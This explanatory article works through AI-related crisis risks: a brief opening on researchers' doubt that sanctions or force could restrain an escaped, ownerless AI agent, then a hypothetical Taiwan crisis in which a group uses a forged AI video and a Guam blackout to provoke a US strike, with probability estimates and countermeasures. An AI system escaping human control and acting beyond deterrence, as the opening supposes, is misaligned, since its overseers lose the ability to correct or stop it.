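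An AI agent with no owner might not respond to threats either. Generous and colleagues doubt that sanctions, legal liability or even force would influence a powerful AI system outside human control. They recommend studying such systems on isolated computers and preparing teams to deal with one that escapes.

### A forged video and a blackout during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose Chinese ships are holding a large exercise around Taiwan and American forces are on alert. C, a well-funded group that wants a war, cuts the power on Guam, an American island with a major bomber base. An hour later, it leaks a forged video in which Chinese commanders order a missile attack on the base, timed for 12 hours after the power cut. American leaders consider bombing the launchers before they can fire.

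China is an obvious suspect. In 2023 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into critical infrastructure on Guam, so investigators might find real Chinese traces near those left by C.

In this illustration, American leaders initially put the chance that China is about to attack at 25 per cent. They think the blackout is five times as likely, and the video three times as likely, if China is about to attack than if it is not. Satellites would detect missile preparations 80 per cent of the time before an attack and 40 per cent of the time during an ordinary exercise.

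| Evidence so far | Chance of attack, counting the video | Chance of attack, ignoring the video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blackout | 25% | 25% |
| After the blackout | 63% | 63% |
| After the video | 83% | 63% |
| Satellites see no preparations | 63% | 36% |
| Satellites see preparations | 91% | 77% |

With exposed forces and the earlier threshold of 80 per cent, the video alone is enough to tip the decision towards a strike.

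At hour 0, backup power and separate communications help most because they keep the base in contact with Washington. A pledge about nuclear command systems would not cover a civilian power grid. The declared threat of punishment has already failed to deter C, though the president can still promise to find whoever cut the power.

At hour 1, analysts can check the video's provenance within minutes, but they find no signed record. A genuine leak probably wouldn't have one either, so its absence should not change their estimate of whether the video is real. Platform labels do not help because C used an open-weight model that adds no mark.

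By hour 2, a rule against acting on a single unverified source could be decisive, because it keeps the estimate at 63 per cent without anyone having to prove that the video is false. If the video were real, the Americans would lose valuable time by following the rule.

Satellite images might arrive around hour 3. If they show no preparations, the estimate falls to 36 per cent. If they do, it stays just below the threshold at 77 per cent, but only if leaders are still ignoring the video.

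By hour 4, Beijing could publish a signed denial, but an offer over a crisis channel to let the Americans check some of the launchers would be better evidence.

Between hours 6 and 12, experts may find a flaw in the video, or nothing conclusive. The Americans could fly their bombers to other bases and wait, but China might mistake their departure for the start of an attack. If hour 12 passes without missiles, the video becomes much less convincing.

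Tracing comes later. If C had used a hosted model, the company's logs might identify the account within days. Agent identifiers would help little, since C's agents carried none. As with the false flag at the 2018 Olympics, researchers might doubt the apparent source within days, but formal accusations could take years. Sharing evidence could speed this up if C had also attacked Chinese networks. Nuclear forensics would not help, because no bomb exploded.

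C could also set the supposed attack for one hour after the leak instead of eleven. The satellite images might then come too late, and the Americans would have to rely on the single-source rule, working communications and any missile warning from their own sensors.
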